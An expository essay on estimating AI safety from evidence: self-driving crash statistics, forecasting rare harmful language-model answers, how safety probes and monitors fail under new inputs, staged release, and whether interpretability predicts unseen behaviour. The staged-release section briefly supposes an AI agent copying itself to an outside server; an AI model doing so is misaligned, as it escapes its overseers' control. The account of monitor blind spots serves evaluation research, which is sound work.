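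Even if the fleet is better, the test in the last row has a one-in-five chance of failing to show it. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is more than every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, but less than every figure for deaths. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of street. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three such crashes instead of 58. It doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about them.

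Kalra and Paddock were too pessimistic about injuries, mainly because the difference was much larger than 20 per cent, and large differences show up sooner. They were right that the evidence would not exist before release, since Waymo collected most of these miles while running a taxi service.

Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found an improvement, counting 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But the size of the reduction varies by city and by analysis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Waymo's own figures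 for crashes with injuries, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90 per cent. The two analyses cover different miles and apparently different kinds of crash, so both may be right, but neither ranking is a safe basis for predicting the result in a new city.

The record also has gaps that more of the same driving won't fill. It leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. It also combines many versions of the software, so a fault in the latest version would hardly affect the total. Waymo acknowledges that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics. The company uses other methods, including simulation, to decide whether each new version is safe enough, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

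One objection to the RAND calculation is that it uses only the miles driven, although no developer puts a car on the road without other reasons to think it safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes work that includes those reasons. Even with them included, strong claims remained hard to prove, and the final confidence depended heavily on people's initial confidence, much as in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis.

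### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three counts every clean conversation the same, whether or not the assistant came close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took near misses into account. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request it refused once may still have, say, a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*.

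To forecast how dangerous the worst request in a large deployment will be, a developer

1. measures the elicitation probability of each request in a small sample,
2. converts each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*),
3. takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to them against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and
4. extends the line to the size of the deployment.

If the line holds, −ln *p* for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor every time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.001, −ln *p* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 3.9, so the developer can forecast, before seeing any harmful answer, that the worst request in 100,000 should succeed about 2 per cent of the time.

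Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and made forecasts from small samples of them. They mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than collecting thousands of answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, the share was 72 per cent. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and theirs were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

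A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer could still use such a forecast to decide whether to delay a release, and a clean record provides no comparable warning.

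The method depends on the ten highest scores, so an unlucky sample can make the forecast wrong. The experiments also extended the line by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to extend that far, but nobody has checked. Most importantly, they drew the small and large samples from the same source, so the forecast doesn't cover an attacker who studies the model and invents a new kind of request.

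An engineer could apply the same idea to an activation reader, whose descriptions also vary between runs. She would run it 100 times on each of 1,000 activations, record how often the descriptions of each activation were seriously wrong, and forecast the highest error rate among a million activations. She would have to recognise wrong descriptions, so for now the method would work only for facts she can check against the conversation.

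### When the inputs are new

All of these calculations concern rare events within a familiar mix of inputs. If the mix changes, the best-known result is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for classifiers:

ε<sub>new</sub>(*h*) ≤ ε<sub>old</sub>(*h*) + ½ *d*(old, new) + λ

Here *h* is a classifier, such as the company's probe, from some class of classifiers, such as all linear probes. The terms on the right are as follows.

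- ε<sub>old</sub>(*h*) is the probe's error rate on the old inputs, which ordinary testing measures.
- ½ *d*(old, new) describes how differently the old and new inputs look to linear probes. Take any two linear probes and find the share of old inputs on which they disagree, then the share of new ones. This term is the largest gap between the two shares that any pair can produce.
- λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single linear probe could achieve. It is small if one probe could handle both kinds of input well.

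If the terms are 2, 10 and 1 per cent, the probe's error on the new inputs is at most 13 per cent.

The engineer can estimate the middle term from an unlabelled sample of the new inputs, but she needs labels to estimate λ. Before the new inputs arrive, she has neither the sample nor the labels. The middle term could then be as high as 100 per cent, and a guarantee that the error rate won't exceed 102 per cent is worthless. Reducing the probe's test error from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would only lower that limit to 101 per cent.

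A probe can also fail on inputs that look familiar. Suppose the company changes its policy and forbids a fifth of the requests it used to allow. The inputs may be exactly the same as before, so the middle term is zero, but any probe must be wrong about that fifth under either the old policy or the new one, so λ is at least 20 per cent. An update to the assistant could have the same effect if a pattern of activations that used to accompany harmful requests came to accompany harmless ones.

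A cruder limit depends only on how common the new inputs are. If they make up 1 per cent of traffic, they can add at most one percentage point to the overall error rate, even if the probe gets every one of them wrong. That may be good enough for a spam filter, but for a company with a billion conversations a day, it could mean ten million wrong verdicts daily, all on requests that nobody had prepared for.

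### Equal scores, different behaviour

The bound is a worst case, and many classifiers perform much better on new inputs than it guarantees. But test scores may not show which ones will. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use *underspecification* for cases in which a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently in use.

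They illustrate the problem with an epidemic. In its early days, a standard model predicts that infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/*D*

where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and *D* is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Suppose the observed rate is 0.25. This fits β = 0.5 with *D* = 4, and equally well β = 0.35 with *D* = 10. Both versions match the early data perfectly. Yet in the first, about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 36 per cent. More early data wouldn't settle the matter, whereas a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would.

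D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in neural networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Networks with almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images could differ noticeably on pixelated photographs or on retinal images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

Probes have the same problem. Kramár and colleagues sensibly kept the best of 100 training runs, but if several runs score about the same, their scores don't indicate which will work best against next year's jailbreaks. Similarly, two explanations of why the assistant blocks requests may fit every tested request but lead to different predictions about the next one.

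The engineer can use this by keeping several probes and running them all on new traffic. When two probes classify a conversation in opposite ways, exactly one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 10 per cent of the new conversations, she knows without labelling anything that their average error rate on the new traffic is at least 5 per cent. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because probes trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

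### Releasing in stages

No test before release can settle these matters, so the practical response is to limit how much harm an undiscovered failure can do. A company can use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand. After *n* conversations without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the company should expect no more than about three failures in the next *n* conversations. Doubling its record at each stage would take it from a million conversations to a billion in ten steps. Expanding that far in one step would risk up to 3,000 failures before it had a chance to respond.

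The first stages should include a random sample of all users, because volunteers or customers in one country may never send the requests that cause trouble elsewhere. This sample still leaves out people who start using the system only because it can do something new, and attackers who wait until it is worth attacking. The company therefore has to keep checking after the last stage. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far in live use, which could give a warning before the first harmful answer and would reflect changes in what people ask.

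For the probe, continued checking means labelling some new conversations every week. The engineer should label a random sample, conversations on which her probes disagree, and conversations that a simple classifier can easily tell apart from last year's traffic. The last group would show her where the inputs have changed in ways that affect the middle term of the bound.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. The company therefore shouldn't credit a retrained probe with the old probe's whole record. It can run the new probe on stored conversations, then run both probes side by side on live traffic before switching the old one off. Regulators can also work in stages. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules with scheduled reviews, so that the requirements change as evidence comes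 in.

Staged release works only if somebody notices the failures and can undo the damage. A wrongful block meets both conditions, since the programmer complains and the engineer lifts the block. If an AI agent copied itself to an outside server, or if a monitor missed the one request that helped someone build a weapon, a small first stage would make the failure less likely to happen early but no less serious.

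## Whether knowing the mechanism predicts behaviour beyond the tests

A company worried about failures it cannot undo would like to know in advance how its assistant will behave in new situations. More testing helps only up to a point, because tests cover only a sample of possible inputs. Knowing the mechanism could help more. For example, someone who knows that a calculator adds column by column, with carrying, can predict its answers without trying every pair of numbers. If researchers could describe a neural network's computation equally well, their description would also cover inputs that nobody had tried. This is the strongest claim for interpretability, and it is close to true for at least one small network.

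### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the others. Much later in training, it became almost perfect on those too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

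The researchers worked out from the weights and activations how the finished network adds. It turns each number *a* into angles 2π*ka*/113, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Standard trigonometric identities then give the sines and cosines of the summed angles, and each possible answer *c* gets the score

score(*c*) = Σ α<sub>k</sub> cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where α<sub>k</sub> is the weight of each wave. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single value of *k* would not be enough, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998. With five values, the waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

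This formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. With the five frequencies removed, the network did no better than guessing, but with all the others removed it did slightly better than the intact network. Anyone who knew the formula could have predicted that the network would correctly answer the roughly 8,900 pairs left out of training. Its results on the training pairs could not have shown this, because it had also got those right when it was only memorising them.

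However, trying all 12,769 pairs takes very little time, so nobody needed the formula to find out how the network behaves. The formula also leaves 5 per cent of the variation unexplained, and in a larger system a rare failure could come from the unexplained part. An account of one network also may not fit another. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two algorithms ("Clock" and "Pizza").

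### From an explanation to a proof

An explanation of how a model works can sometimes support a guarantee about its behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible lists. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. On average, attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1.

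This makes it possible to check many lists at once. Suppose the largest number is 20 and the other three are at most 18. In the worst case all three are 18, and 20 still gets about 80 per cent of the attention (3.44² / (3.44² + 3)). That one calculation covers 27,436 lists. A proof also has to show that the network copies the number correctly and that no other part of it interferes. Gross and colleagues assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

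The table shows the average accuracy that different proofs guaranteed:

| How the proof works | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three parts and check each exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation, without one mathematical refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

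The proof is valid for any weights, so a mistaken explanation makes the guarantee weak but not false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations found by other methods. A more accurate and precise explanation lets a short proof guarantee higher accuracy.

The main obstacle is noise that nobody can explain. Each simplification introduces a small error, and the proof has to assume that all the errors combine in the worst possible way. In one case, this made the proven limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. These networks have only one layer, whereas a large language model has dozens.

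A proof also needs an exact definition of success and of the inputs it covers. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody can define "harmful request" that precisely or specify what people will ask next year.

### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Without a proof, researchers usually check an explanation by comparing it with the model on inputs they already have. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such agreement holds on new inputs. They trained small transformers to complete strings of nested brackets, such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They then simplified the part of each network that finds the opening bracket to match, as researchers often do before interpreting a network, and ran the simplified version alongside the original.

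On familiar bracket patterns, the original model and its simplified version made nearly the same predictions, even when the researchers kept only four dimensions of the activations involved. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Anyone relying on the simplified version would have expected failures that did not occur.

Another simplification, which forced the network to attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention, made the opposite error. The simplified version matched the original on everything except strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better, so an engineer using it would have expected the original to handle those strings better than it did.

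One likely cause is that researchers usually keep the components of the activations that vary most on familiar data, and those may not be the ones that matter later. For example, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network with only two components kept still identified an easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on a hard one until the researchers kept at least four.

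The problem also appeared in larger networks that Friedman and colleagues trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code, but there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. So a new kind of input doesn't always make an explanation fail, and it is hard to know beforehand which kinds will.

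*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* summarises the evidence on probes built from sparse autoencoder features as promising when data are scarce or corrupted, but often negative on new kinds of data. Such probes seemed likely to work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar inputs. If each feature stands for one concept, a probe built from a few relevant features should depend less on accidental cues, such as brackets at the end of a prompt. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because of disappointing results, some of which came from tests of this idea, and Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the two kinds of probe in 2025.

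The autoencoder may be part of the problem, because it learns its features from a sample of activations. *Rigorous Interpretation* cites a refusal feature that researchers identified on chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. A feature's label can therefore be correct for the data researchers checked it on and wrong for other data.

### Predicting which rule a network will follow

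These failures show that explanations can mislead people about new inputs, but not that they always do. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested prediction directly in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier partner. The researchers left out of training all strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as ")(".

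All the networks scored at least 99 per cent on familiar strings, but they differed on new ones. Some counted brackets and some mostly followed the nesting rule. Of the 30 single-layer networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 18 classified new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have done this on familiar strings, because they would have made many mistakes.

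Li and colleagues then looked at attention on familiar strings only. In some networks, a component consistently distinguished the positions at which closing brackets outnumbered opening ones so far. They predicted that these networks would follow the nesting rule, and compared this forecast with one that used only the networks' training settings, such as the number of layers. These are the AUROCs on networks that the researchers had held back:

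| Basis of the forecast | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| The attention pattern | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

There was no need to look inside the networks when the settings were familiar, but with new settings the attention pattern still helped while the training settings were almost useless. This is good evidence that internal information can be most valuable in situations that ordinary experience doesn't cover, although only six groups of networks were suitable for the comparison with new settings.

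The result gives less support to the idea that predictions work because researchers have found the mechanism. One type of component that predicted the nesting rule worked against it, and networks followed the rule more closely when the researchers disabled these components' attention patterns. An engineer who disabled this component to stop a network from following the rule would have made the network follow it more closely.

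Interventions on familiar inputs could also mislead. Disabling the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup mechanisms that compensate only on familiar data.

The researchers could establish the connection between attention and behaviour because they had hundreds of networks and already knew which rules to look for. A company usually has one assistant and no list of the rules the assistant might be following.

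### Forecasts for larger models

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. One task was to say whether a price lay between two limits. The researchers had already located the activations that carried the intermediate results, such as whether the price was above the lower limit. For each new question, they copied these activations into the model's runs on questions it was known to answer correctly. If the answers changed as the mechanism required, they predicted that the model would get the new question right.

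On familiar price questions, an ordinary probe did better than this method, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.907. When the researchers changed the currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.627 and their method only to 0.856. The table shows results on altered questions from four tasks, using the better version of each method where there were two:

| Task and alteration | Knowledge of the mechanism | Model's own confidence | Ordinary probe | Check of the mechanism |
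|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices, new currency symbol | Good | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to, names from another language | Good | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text added | Partial | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following instructions, prompt reworded | Partial | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The method beat the model's own confidence by a wide margin where researchers understood the mechanism well and by a narrow one where they did not. This is consistent with knowledge of the mechanism causing the advantage, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The first two involve simple rules, which may be easier to predict anyway. The alterations were also mild, changing only irrelevant details and not the task itself.

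*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which participants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level maths problem will also solve altered versions of it, for example with different side lengths for a triangle. The plan includes at least eight models and 30 secret test problems, or about 240 cases in total. In trials on a model with eight billion weights, a probe predicted correctly up to 58 per cent of the time, and a method that used the model's confidence while reasoning did so up to 69 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

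The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026. Participants may use any signal, including output statistics that require no interpretation, so a winning entry would not necessarily be a success for interpretability. The 240 cases share 30 problems, so they provide less evidence than 240 independent cases would.

### The apparent circle

A more general objection is that a company has to test an explanation before trusting it. The company turns to interpretability because it can't test its assistant on unforeseen inputs, but it can't test the explanation on them either. The explanation could therefore fail on new inputs just as the assistant could, and the bound on a probe's error under distribution shift is no more reassuring when the predictor is an explanation.

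Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar distinction for interventions. Researchers who change a component and measure the result over a set of prompts can make claims about the effect on those prompts. They largely cannot verify claims about what the model would have done under an intervention that nobody carried out, unless they have controlled data that supply the answer.

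Proofs like those of Gross and colleagues avoid this circularity because nobody has to trust the explanation behind them. Other explanations can still be useful despite the circularity, because testing an explanation can teach people more than testing the model alone. For example, the formula for modular addition implied that removing five frequencies would ruin the network and that removing the rest would do no harm. Both predictions were correct, which would have been very unlikely if the network had simply memorised its answers. These results don't guarantee anything about new inputs, but they are better evidence than another thousand correct sums from the training set.

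*Rigorous Interpretation* sets three standards for such evidence. An interpretation should be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible result would prove it wrong. It should be *reproducible*, meaning that the same mechanism appears in repeated studies and on other data. It should also be *predictive*, meaning that it implies what will happen under untested conditions.

The paper illustrates the need for predictions with a translation model in whose training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active for "doctor" might represent the profession or the gender. Both interpretations fit the familiar data, so more sentences about male doctors would not help decide between them. The interpretations lead to different predictions about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not, so testing the model on a few such cases could show which is right.

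The paper rates four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. It rates probing as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive, and sparse autoencoders as possibly falsifiable and predictive but not reproducible. These ratings are one group's judgement rather than measurements.

Successful predictions are stronger evidence when they are surprising, just as passes are when the tests are hard. Suppose the engineer thinks her classifier treats a bracket at the end of a prompt as a sign of harm, and so predicts that it will block a harmless knitting pattern that ends in a bracket. If colleagues who don't know her explanation give the block a 10 per cent chance, and the classifier does block the pattern, the odds that she is right rise about tenfold. She has to record the prediction beforehand, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits a result already known.

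Researchers already have a few successes of this kind. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which researchers used an explanation of grokking to predict that networks could lose their ability to generalise or acquire it only partly. Experiments then confirmed both effects. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which researchers inspected a model's attention during a counting task, worked out how it might fail, and built a "visual illusion" that confirmed their account. A track record would also have to include the failed predictions.

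A good record also supports only the kind of claim that people tested. The attention patterns in the bracket networks could be excellent predictors, and engineers who relied on them could still be wrong about what to change.

### What an advance-prediction trial would look like

The company could test its interpretability tools on situations that its engineers have not seen. The engineers cannot write down a prediction about a situation that nobody has imagined, but they can fix in advance the procedure that will make the prediction. In the maths competition, participants likewise submit programs that then run on secret problems.

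1. The engineers freeze the classifier, the tool and their explanation. They give an outside organisation a program, or written instructions for a person, that turns any new request into a probability that the classifier will block it.
2. The outside organisation collects requests that did not exist at that point, such as next quarter's jailbreaks or the first month of traffic from a new country. It also adds cases on which rival explanations disagree.
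3. Other forecasters predict the same results without the tool. They include people with the same time and training, a language model that reads the request, and a simple program that extrapolates from past results.
4. The organisation runs the frozen classifier and scores every forecast, including the failures. If a procedure gives no forecast for a request, it receives the score of the simple program.

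A suitable score for each forecast is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the classifier blocks the request and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the classifier blocks a request, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 and one of 60 per cent scores 0.16. The tool's uplift is the reduction in the average score compared with the best forecaster who didn't use it. The experiments on edited prompts used the same kind of comparison and showed no uplift, but their inputs were small variations on existing conversations.

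The number of situations matters more than the number of requests. A million requests from one new country mostly show how well the tool works there. If the tool made no difference, forecasters using it would still do better in at least 15 of 20 unrelated situations about 2 per cent of the time. If a new situation arose every three months, the company would need five years to collect 20, and it would have replaced the classifier many times by then. Several companies could finish sooner by pooling their results, but that would test the tool across many models rather than one explanation of one model.

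The organisers should also vary how unfamiliar the situations are, from new wording to new languages to new kinds of task. If the uplift shrinks steadily as the situations become less familiar, the company has some idea of how far it can rely on the tool. But the uplift could also be large for new wording and vanish for new languages, in which case a good average would hide where the tool stops helping.
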